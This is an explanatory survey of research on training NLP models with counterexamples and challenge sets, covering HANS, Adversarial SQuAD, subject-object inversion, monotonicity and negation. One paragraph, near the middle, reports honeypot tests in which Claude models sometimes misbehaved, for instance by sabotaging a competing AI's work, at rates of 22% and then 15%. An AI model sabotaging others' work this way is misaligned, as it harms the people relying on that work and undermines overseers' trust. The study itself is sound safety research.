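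Numerical reasoning shows how misleading a closed gap can be. The pairs contain statements such as "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement", and ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, though its MNLI accuracy fell substantially. DA needed 750 examples and also got worse on MNLI. It seemed implausible that a model could learn arithmetic from so few pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the dataset and found that three rules label 82% of its 7,596 pairs correctly:

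1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

None of the rules uses numbers. The rules also explain the drop in performance on MNLI, where "more than" in a hypothesis does not indicate that the answer is "neutral".

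The method is known to provide little evidence about a model's abilities when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, because the model will learn to give that label every time. Liu and colleagues also reported results for the learning rate that gave the best challenge score, which may overstate how much the score on the original test drops.

Later work has found the same drawback elsewhere. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested a large version of RoBERTa with tables as premises. Inoculating the model with 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on counterfactual tests but reduced it on the original ones.

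A model's original score can fall even when the model keeps the underlying ability. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports on three chat models fine-tuned on 9,600 factual question-answer pairs. Their scores on benchmarks that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within three points. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 340 for the models' usual answers. Much of the drop seems to come from the models copying the short answers.

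### Changing the distracting sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced Adversarial SQuAD, the sixth challenge set. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of the paragraph. Many models seemed to answer by looking for a sentence that resembled the question, so Jia and Liang gave each paragraph an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

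The AddSent procedure first alters the question by replacing names, numbers and some other words. It then picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list and combines the two into a statement. Online workers correct the grammar, and the program adds the statement to the end of the paragraph. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a leading model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

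Jia and Liang then retrained one model, BiDAF, on the original data plus a copy of every training example with a distracting sentence added. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary SQuAD barely changed. In a second test, they put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model trained without distractors. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar names.

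Such a narrow result does not show that training on challenge examples fails in general. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, instead varied the added data by inserting each distractor at a random place and drawing its fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type. In both augmented training sets below, a fifth of the examples contained distractors. The figures are F1 scores for a stronger model related to BiDAF.

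| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Distractor at random place | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With varied examples | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Position mattered far more than the choice of fake answers. A model trained with distractors only at the end scored about 28 points lower when they came at the start, while a model trained with a fixed list of fake answers lost about 4 points when the list changed. Placing distractors at random keeps a model from using position to identify them.

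Training on the varied data lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD by about 1 point. All four challenge tests used sentences generated in much the same way, so the experiment shows that the training transfers across positions and names, but not that it transfers to other kinds of misleading text.

### How diverse do the added examples have to be?

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, directly tested whether a successfully inoculated model has learned a general rule. They took a BERT model already fine-tuned on MNLI and studied two kinds of inference. They turned MNLI premises into templates, asked online workers to fill the gaps, and combined the answers into hundreds of sentences per template, so they could vary one property of the training data while holding others fixed.

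The first kind of inference concerns two ways of expressing the same event, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The non-entailed pairs drop an object, so that a promise to lend Italy some land becomes a promise to lend Italy. Each hypothesis consists almost entirely of words from its premise, and BERT behaved as the overlap heuristic predicts, scoring 99.9% on entailed pairs and 2.3% on non-entailed pairs. After training on 4,000 examples of varied complexity, it scored about 90% on the non-entailed pairs and lost about 2 points on MNLI. By the logic of inoculation, BERT had failed at first because MNLI lacked such examples.

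The controlled tests mostly support that reading. BERT handled verbs that were absent from the added data about as well as familiar ones, but it did less well on unfamiliar syntax. Training on short, simple sentences worked well for other simple sentences but less well for long sentences with deeply embedded verbs, whereas training on complex sentences worked for both. Someone building such data would do better to vary the sentence structure than to collect more verbs.

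The second kind concerns numbers, as in "There are 3 apples on the table" and "There are more than 2 apples on the table". Here too BERT eventually succeeded on new templates, after about 10,000 examples, but its MNLI score fell by up to 6.5 points. Under standard inoculation, one would again attribute the initial failure to the original training data.

Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges, using the same templates. Accuracy on those other ranges stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples, although BERT did much better on new sentences with numbers from the trained range. They conclude that BERT had mostly memorized which number in a pair is larger. This is plausible because twenty numbers form only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples repeat each pair about fifty times.

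They also describe this as an inherent weakness of the model, but that is less certain. When a training set covers only twenty numbers, memorizing the pairs works perfectly, so training does little to push BERT toward a more general rule. The experiment does show that a model can pass a challenge set yet fail as soon as the test includes numbers outside the training range.

### Tests on large language models

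The same narrow learning appears in newer models and with newer training methods. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to track what characters in a story believe. The model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for a correct final answer. Training on yes-or-no questions about conversations from the FANToM dataset raised its accuracy on such questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when it had to list which characters in the dataset's conversations knew a particular fact, its accuracy fell slightly, from 43.0% to 40.9%.

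A second dataset, HiToM, has template-generated stories with nested beliefs. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks an object is, and a fourth-order question asks where Anne thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks it is. The untrained model scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. Real belief tracking would probably not be easier with four levels than with one. Sarangi and Salam infer that the model had learned a pattern in the templates. Training on fourth-order questions alone lowered first-order accuracy to 35.0%, which supports this inference.

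Sarangi and Salam kept the OpenToM dataset out of training, and none of their seven training mixtures made a significant difference to performance on it. The model was small and the training sets had only 900 examples per dataset, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Reinforcement learning sometimes has broader benefits. Sarangi and Salam contrast their findings with Logic-RL, a project in which practice on artificial logic puzzles also improved performance in mathematics.

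Two other experiments showed little transfer, with one exception. In *SATQuest* (2025), training on logic problems in mathematical notation barely helped with equivalent problems written as stories or in a standard machine-readable format. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a model fine-tuned on mathematics tasks with altered rules improved on most of the training tasks but largely failed on new examples. The exception was one simple rule that applied everywhere, for which accuracy rose by 55.1 points on new examples and 46.8 points on the training examples.

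Distractors also remain a problem, and training against them helps within limits. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic word problems with controlled numbers of irrelevant facts. On problems that needed five steps, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26% of the time with one irrelevant fact and 2% of the time with fifteen. Training on problems with many distractors improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. But models trained on problems of two to seven steps did much worse on longer ones, similar to BERT's trouble with long comparatives. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) similarly finds that variety in the format and length of fine-tuning data affects transfer far more than the amount of data.

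Training on examples that closely match a test does not even guarantee a good score on it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes an attempt to make its Claude models resist "honeypots", test scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging a competing AI's work. The researchers trained Claude on its own responses to very similar scenarios, keeping only those in which it had behaved well. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. In a longer report on the same work, Anthropic says that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

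Even a model's score on a dataset it wasn't trained on may be a poor guide to its score on a third. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI. They added no counterexamples, and tested each model on seven other datasets throughout training. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS. Like HANS, PAWS consists of sentence pairs with high word overlap, and guessing on it gives 50%.

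For some models, doing unusually well on one dataset, given accuracy on the training task, went with doing unusually well on another. For others the relationship was negative, and larger models did not show a more consistent pattern. An improvement on HANS therefore needs checking on several other datasets before it can count as evidence that a model has stopped relying on word overlap.

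## Does swapping subjects and objects teach a model to use syntax?

When McCoy and colleagues added examples from the HANS templates, BERT learned those templates but generalized only partly to the ones they withheld. Min and colleagues ran a harder test. They added a single construction, made by swapping subjects and objects in ordinary MNLI sentences, and checked whether BERT improved on others. Its accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases rose from 0.28 to 0.73, and it improved on several constructions absent from the added data. But it also began to reject many entailments it had previously accepted.

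### Two explanations for BERT's failure

Min and colleagues tested two explanations of why BERT fails HANS. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that pretraining left BERT without some of the syntactic information that HANS requires. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT has this information but doesn't use it for inference, because few MNLI examples show that it matters.

The hypotheses predict different results. If BERT lacks the information, fine-tuning has to teach it from scratch how each construction affects entailment. That should take many examples, and training on one construction should do little to improve performance on others. If BERT has the information but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to get it to use syntax, and performance on other constructions should improve too.

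Both hypotheses could be right, each for a different part of syntax. An intermediate position is also possible, since a model's representations can contain information that is hard to extract (later work calls the ease of extracting it "extractability").

### How the researchers made the examples

Min and colleagues used the parse trees that come with MNLI to find simple transitive sentences, leaving out the telephone conversations because their parses are less reliable. The main verb had to have exactly one object and could not be "be" or "have". The subject and the object both had to be full noun phrases, which excludes pronouns such as "me".

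A program then transformed each sentence in one of two ways. Inversion swaps the subject and the object and adjusts the verb if necessary, so "The carriage made a lot of noise" becomes "A lot of noise made the carriage". Passivization turns an active sentence into a passive one, which by itself leaves the meaning unchanged.

Each transformation came in two versions. The "original premise" version keeps the MNLI premise and transforms the hypothesis. The "transformed hypothesis" version instead pairs the MNLI hypothesis with its transformation. In the source pair below, the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" entails the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos".

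| Strategy | New premise | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection | Non-entailment |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection | Non-entailment |
| Passivization, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection | Same as the source pair (here entailment) |
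| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection | Entailment |
| Passivization of the inverted sentence, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos | Non-entailment |
| Shuffling | The MNLI premise with its words in random order | collection This Grecos El small 16 contains | Random |

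Only the transformed-hypothesis version of inversion reliably produces direct counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. When the original premise is kept, the hypothesis can include words that the premise lacks, such as "contain" in the first row. The transformed-hypothesis version also doesn't need an NLI dataset, because it makes each pair from a single sentence, and the MNLI label of the source pair doesn't matter.

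The program assigned the labels by rule, and some are wrong. It labeled every inversion neutral, but if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. Other inverted sentences, including the one about the carriage, make little sense. Min and colleagues did not filter out the mislabeled examples or the nonsensical ones.

The largest set for each strategy had 1,215 examples, the most that inversion with the original premise could produce. The medium sets had 405 examples, about 0.1% the size of the MNLI training set, and the small sets had 101. A combined set mixed inverted and passivized examples and was cut to the same size. The shuffled set was a control. If it had helped as much as inversion, the benefit could not have come from syntactic information in the new sentences.

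The researchers fine-tuned BERT five times for each combination of strategy and size, and fifteen times for inversion with a transformed hypothesis. For comparison, they used the 100 ordinary BERT models described earlier. They sampled each set only once, so the averages don't show how much a result depends on which 101 or 405 sentences were chosen.

### Which added examples worked

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84 or 0.85 in every condition. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed overlap cases of HANS, where ordinary BERT scores 0.28.

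| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Inversion, original premise | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Passivization, original premise | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Combined, transformed hypothesis | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Combined, original premise | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling with random labels | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

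Inversion with a transformed hypothesis worked best, and tripling the augmentation set from 405 to 1,215 examples added almost nothing. Shuffling did not help. Many of the smaller differences may be noise, since some strategies got better and then worse as the set grew. If single runs vary as much as they do for ordinary BERT, the average of five runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Passivization helped less. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may learn from the word "by" to use word order only when such a marker is present. But passivization did not help even with passives. On the non-entailed passives in HANS, accuracy was 0.01 with the large passivization set and 0.13 with the large inversion set. The 0.54 for passivization with the original premise is also hard to explain, because the transformation preserves meaning and these pairs were not designed to contradict the heuristic.

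### What improved and what got worse

The next table shows both halves of HANS, before and after adding the large inversion set with transformed hypotheses.

| HANS cases | Non-entailed: before | Non-entailed: after | Entailed: before | Entailed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0.19 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Relative clauses | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
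| Untangled relative clauses | – | – | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Conjunctions | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Passives | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| All overlap cases | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| All subsequence cases | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| All constituent cases | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Subject-object swap is the construction closest to the added data, though the vocabulary differs. Accuracy on it was 0.53 with 101 added examples and 1.00 with 405. Accuracy also improved on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which is more surprising. Before augmentation, BERT usually predicted that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" implies "The banker called the tourists". Afterwards, it classified such inferences correctly 83% of the time.

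Accuracy on the entailed overlap cases fell from 0.96 to 0.77, so overall HANS accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.62. The model still mostly relied on the subsequence and constituent heuristics. The main exception was sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not imply "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.50.

The medium combined set gave the highest overall accuracy, 0.65. It scored 0.64 on the non-entailed overlap cases, somewhat lower than inversion alone, but kept 0.92 accuracy on the entailed ones. This is probably because some of its passives were entailments with nearly complete overlap, which would make BERT less likely to reject every pair of that kind. The comparison rests on five runs, but it suggests that counterexamples can be added without the loss on entailed pairs. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating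 Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) reports a similar overall score, 67%, for a BERT model that it describes as made robust by data augmentation without HANS examples.

### Syntax, or a weaker preference for "entailment"?

A model can score better on non-entailed pairs by answering "entailment" less often. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) gives an extreme example. Focal loss changes the training objective to give less weight to examples the model already gets right. At its strongest setting, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases rose from 7% to 90%, while its accuracy on entailed ones fell from 99% to 15%. The average of the two accuracies stayed at 53%, so BERT had become no better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. At milder settings, the average rose by at most 4 points.

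By the same measure, inversion did more than change BERT's preference on the overlap cases, where the average of the two halves rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The average rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 on the subsequence cases and from 0.56 to 0.58 on the constituent cases. Most of the reported gain on subsequences therefore seems to come from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often. With inversion, BERT even rejected some entailed hypotheses more often than non-entailed ones. It wrongly rejected 29% of entailed hypotheses when a relative clause modified the object, as in "The artists avoided the actors that performed", which entails "The artists avoided the actors". It correctly rejected only 13% of non-entailed hypotheses when a relative clause modified the subject.

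Even the gain on overlap cases may not come from syntax. BERT could have learned that a hypothesis is not entailed if its words come in a different order from the premise. The order changes in the HANS examples of the four non-entailed constructions that improved most. BERT improved least on non-entailed passives and on subsequence and constituent pairs, where the shared words stay in the same order. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", although every word of the second sentence appears in the same order in the first.

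But a pure word-order rule would reject all entailed pairs whose order changes, and BERT still accepted most of them. It accepted 76% of the pairs that untangle a relative clause, such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager", which implies "The judges saw the athlete". It accepted only 17% of the non-entailed relative clause pairs. It would be hard to do this without using some information about who did what to whom. For passives, BERT accepted 67% of the valid inferences and 87% of the invalid ones, which is worse than guessing. BERT most likely learned a mixture of some use of syntax, some sensitivity to changes in order, and a general tendency not to answer "entailment".

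A model can also use a sentence's implausibility as a shortcut. Kim, Malon and Kadav had already tried similar augmentation in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018). They turned SNLI hypotheses into passives, and reversed the roles to make contradictions, such as "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Before retraining, their three models labeled at most 5% of the reversed passives correctly. After retraining, ESIM and an early OpenAI language model scored 98% and 99%, while DA, which ignores word order, scored 50%.

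However, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses also caught 96% of the reversed passives. It could reject the hypothesis about the woman and the umbrella without seeing the premise, because an umbrella can't use a woman. Kim and colleagues therefore made a second set by swapping people's names in factual claims, where either order is plausible. The hypothesis-only classifier caught only 16% of these. After retraining, ESIM scored 62% and the OpenAI model 75%, on a test set of only 69 examples.

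Many of Min and colleagues' inverted sentences are also implausible. But implausibility cannot explain why their model scored 1.00 on the subject-object swaps in HANS, where the nouns are plausible in either role.

### Did BERT already have the information?

The small amount of added data is the best evidence for the missed connection hypothesis. BERT is unlikely to have learned how relative clauses and prepositional phrases work from 405 swapped sentences. It more likely had much of this information already, and the new examples led it to use some of it.

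Min and colleagues take the poor results on passives as possible evidence for the other hypothesis. If pretraining did not teach BERT passives well, a little extra training would not be enough, and BERT would need many passive examples. This fits BERT's success on passives after McCoy and colleagues trained it on the HANS templates, though it could also have memorized those. But the poor results might instead come from the inverted pairs, which compare two active sentences, so BERT can label them correctly by comparing word order. BERT may have learned how passives work in pretraining without learning from these examples when to apply that information.

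One way to separate the explanations is to look inside models before any fine-tuning. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this for BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter model. The study compared each model's internal representations of 94 simple sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its representations of several altered versions of each. In all four models, the sentence was closer to "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the meaning, than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", which preserves it. People rating the same kinds of pairs judged the passive more similar.

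The information may still be present, since it might make up only a small part of the representation. Denning and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to tell whether two sentences assign the same roles, using 1,200 sentences in twelve constructions. They trained each classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, so that it could not succeed by learning particular sentence patterns. They found little evidence of role information in the models' hidden units. They also tested attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's representation draws on the others. They could do this only for BERT, where some heads reliably carried role information.

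Both of Min and colleagues' hypotheses fit part of this result. BERT encodes who did what to whom somewhere in the network, as the missed connection hypothesis requires, but little of that information reaches the representation that an NLI classifier uses. Fine-tuning therefore has to do more than teach the classifier to use information already in that representation.

The evidence that pretrained models have the relevant grammar is stronger for relative clauses. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* examined Pythia and Gemma 3 models on seven constructions in which a phrase belongs to a gap later in the sentence, including relative clauses and questions with "who". A few attention heads in the early to middle layers handled all seven. These models are newer than BERT and of a different type, but a shared mechanism like this might explain why some constructions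 improve together while others, like passives, do not.

### Teaching word order in other ways

Min and colleagues' shuffled examples had random labels, so BERT could learn from them only that shuffled text is unpredictable. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) instead gave every shuffled example the same label, "invalid". They made these examples by cutting sentences into pieces of one, two or three words and shuffling the pieces. They added as many shuffled examples as ordinary ones, hundreds of times more than Min and colleagues used.

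BERT's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% on non-entailed subsequence cases and from 2.7% to 11.5% on non-entailed constituent cases, and it stayed above 99% on the entailed versions of both. The subsequence gain is larger than the one from inversion and came with almost no loss of accuracy on entailed subsequence cases, although shuffled sentences teach nothing specific about subsequences. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also report a substantial gain on non-entailed overlap cases, but an unexpected drop on entailed ones. Their results are averages over three runs, and their method changes more than the data because it gives the classifier a fourth possible answer.

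Another approach is to state the roles outright. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, appended a parser's analysis to each training sentence. For example, "Someone takes the drink" was followed by a list identifying "takes" as the verb, "someone" as the one who acts and "the drink" as the thing acted on. The test sentences had no such lists.

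This had little effect on HANS accuracy. BERT's accuracy on all overlap cases, both entailed and non-entailed, rose from 62.9% to 69.8%, but the increase could be due to chance because there were five runs with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. RoBERTa's accuracy fell slightly from 83.3%.

The effect was clearer on SWAG, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a described situation. Moosavi and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each question with the premise, but with its subject and object swapped. For the premise "Someone holds up a key", the new wrong answer was "a key holds up someone". With the lists, BERT's accuracy on these questions rose from 27.7% to 47.1% and RoBERTa's from 49.1% to 60.9%, while BERT's accuracy on ordinary SWAG questions fell from 81.1% to 79.1%.

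Some of BERT's reliance on word overlap may come from pretraining, in which case correcting the imbalance in MNLI would not remove all of it. The evidence is from SWAG, where a simple classifier that used only word overlap scored 26%, close to guessing. The heuristic was therefore of little use on the training data, but BERT still tended to choose the answers that repeated the premise.

### Monotonicity

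Subject-object inversion targets one way in which word overlap misleads. Other researchers have built training sets for logical inferences, where relying on overlap can lead a model to accept invalid inferences or reject valid ones. For example, "All workers joined for a French dinner" implies that all workers joined for a dinner, and also that all new workers joined for a French dinner. The first inference is called upward because it replaces a phrase with a more general one, and the second is called downward because it replaces a phrase with a more specific one. Whether a replacement is valid depends on words such as "all", "no" and "if" and on their place in the sentence. Downward inferences can add words that the premise lacks, so a model that relies on overlap will tend to reject them.

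In *HELP*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) generated 36,000 such pairs with a program that found words like "every" or "no" in parsed sentences and determined which kind of replacement each position allows. The program then substituted a more general or more specific word from a dictionary, or dropped a modifier, and assigned the label by rule. As with inversion, the results were somewhat rough, with 146 of 500 sampled pairs sounding unnatural.

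Adding these pairs to MNLI lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. On a hand-written diagnostic test, its score on downward inferences rose from −67.5 to 29.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, though that part of the test has only 30 problems. Gains on more general datasets were smaller. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 60.0% on SICK, a dataset of 4,927 test pairs, and from 65.0% to 68.8% on 80 problems from the logic test FraCaS, a gain of three problems. A different set of 500,000 generated pairs helped less and reduced BERT's MNLI accuracy by about 5 to 6 points, so the number of pairs was not the most important factor.

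This training did not remove the overlap heuristic either. Every model, with or without the added data, got the same 68 diagnostic and FraCaS problems wrong. In 44 of them, every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise but the inference was invalid, as when inferring "He is in London" from "He is either in London or in Paris".

A larger test shows a drawback much like that of inversion. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) collected 5,382 problems from online workers and linguistics publications for *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* With the HELP data, BERT's accuracy on downward inferences rose from 22.8% to 70.3%, while its accuracy on upward inferences fell from 82.7% to 76.0%. When they trained BERT on downward examples alone, it got better at downward inferences and worse at upward ones. Training on upward examples had the opposite effect.

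The most revealing problems contain two words that each reverse the direction of inference. "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" implies "Every cook who is not a man ran", because "not" reverses the effect of "every". BERT's accuracy on these problems fell from 74.2% to 28.7% after augmentation. It had apparently learned to switch direction when a sentence contained a word like "every" or "not", but not how two such words combine. BERT also gave the same answers when Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few", even though this changes the direction.

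### Logic and negation

BERT can do very well on narrower sets. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) built eight sets of generated sentences, which they call fragments. The fragments cover negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals, comparatives and two levels of monotonicity. A typical premise is "Dave has only visited Israel", which contradicts "Dave didn't visit Israel".

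BERT models trained on ordinary NLI data averaged 47.3% on the six logic fragments and 62.8% on the two monotonicity fragments. Further training on up to 3,000 examples of a fragment raised these averages to 98.0% and 97.8%, but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points on average. To limit that drop, the researchers tried many training settings and chose the one with the highest average of the fragment score and the original benchmark score.

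These results show that BERT can learn each fragment, but they provide little evidence about transfer. The logic test sets used new names of people and places but the same sentence templates, and Richardson and colleagues leave open whether the models generalize further. They report that models trained only on the fragments did badly on a hand-written diagnostic test, even though it covers many of the same logical phenomena. Training only on fragments is not quite the same as adding them to MNLI, but the result suggests that a high score on a fragment can reflect knowledge of its templates.

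In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tried to make models sensitive to negation before fine-tuning. They took pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences and used grammatical rules to add or remove a negation in the second. BERT and RoBERTa then learned to tell the real continuation from the altered one. For example, "It didn't display any images" is a sensible continuation of "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" is not. In a second task, the models predicted whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Neither task needs human labels, and the rules reversed the meaning correctly in 96 of 100 sampled sentences.

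Training on either task improved results on nine benchmarks, three of them NLI sets with added negations. The main one was CondaQA, which asks questions about several edited versions of the same passage. The continuation task raised the larger BERT model's accuracy from 48.5% to 51.9%, and the share of questions it answered correctly for every version of a passage from 3.6% to 11.1%. For the smaller BERT model, that share hardly changed (3.4% to 3.6%). The transfer is broader than in the studies of fragments, because the models learned from one task and improved on others, but the larger model still got at least one version wrong for nearly nine in ten questions.

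Pretraining on syntax itself also gives uneven results. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trained a language model to transform sentences and then gave it 100 examples of a particular transformation. The model produced the correct passive 57.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the ordinary model T5. On a transformation that emphasizes the verb, both scored under 4%. The experiment did not test inference, so it is not known whether a model that makes better passives also reasons better about them.

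Newer models may need less help with negation, at least internally. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) used only sentences with "did not" to locate internal activity that tracks negation in two small recent language models, Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-8B. Without refitting, the same activity also tracked negation in other forms, including "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to", which contains no negation word. Testing other forms is useful because *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* found that this search method can overfit to narrow sets of sentences. In Phi-4 Mini, the internal activity was more stable across these forms than the model's answers were, much as the missed connection hypothesis would predict.

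## Why do a few counterexamples sometimes suffice and sometimes fail?

Min and colleagues improved BERT's handling of several constructions by adding 405 swapped sentences, about 0.1% of its training data. The same year, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) reported in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* that counterexamples making up 1% of the training data often moved a network from one shortcut to another instead of teaching it the right rule. Later experiments suggest that much depends on how easily a model can detect the feature that determines the label, compared with the shortcut. Pretraining and the kinds of example already in the training data also matter.

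### Two features and four kinds of example

Jha and colleagues reduce the problem to two yes-or-no features. The target feature determines the label, while the spurious feature usually accompanies the target feature in training but does not determine the label. For the lexical overlap heuristic, the target feature is whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and the spurious feature is whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. These two features divide examples into four kinds, illustrated below with invented pairs.

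| Kind of example | Premise | Hypothesis | Complete overlap? | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | The actor paid the judge | The doctor danced | No | No |
| Spurious-only (counterexample) | The actor paid the judge | The judge paid the actor | Yes | No |
| Target-only | The actor paid the judge | Someone gave the judge money | No | Yes |

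If a training set contains only "both" and "neither" examples, the target and spurious features always agree, and a model can label every training example correctly using either one. Counterexamples show that the spurious feature is not enough for a "yes", and target-only examples show that it is not necessary.

A training set needs both counterexamples and target-only examples to single out the right rule. Without target-only examples, a model can label all its training data correctly by answering "yes" only when both features are present. It would then pass any test made of counterexamples but still reject every entailment worded differently from its premise.

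Counterexamples to the overlap heuristic are easier to produce than entailments with different wording. A program can generate the counterexamples from templates or by swapping nouns, but the entailments usually need a human writer, as Jha and colleagues point out. Most augmentation research has therefore added only counterexamples.

### An experiment with number sequences

Jha and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could control all four kinds. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the label was yes or no. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. They tried four target features, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

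1. The sequence contains a 1.
2. It begins with a repeated number, as in 5 5 11 12.
3. Its first and last numbers are the same.
4. It contains two identical numbers next to each other, anywhere.

The model was a small recurrent network with about 13 million parameters and no pretraining. Its initial training set had 200,000 examples, half "both" and half "neither". The researchers added 0 to 100,000 counterexamples and 0 to 100,000 target-only examples, in a hundred combinations. They trained 1,191 models, about three for each combination and target feature. The test sequences used different numbers from the training sequences, so a network could not succeed by memorizing pairs of numbers.

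They then used regression to estimate how adding more of each kind of example affects accuracy on each kind of test example, controlling for dataset size and label balance. In the table, a positive coefficient (β) means that accuracy rises as more examples are added, and a larger one means a stronger relationship.

| Added examples | Accuracy on spurious-only | Accuracy on target-only | Accuracy on both | Accuracy on neither |
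|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant) | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Target-only | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

Adding counterexamples to the training data helped with other counterexamples but had no detectable effect on target-only cases. It also lowered accuracy on the "both" cases, where the spurious feature points to the right answer. BERT's accuracy on entailed overlap cases likewise fell when Min and colleagues added inversions.

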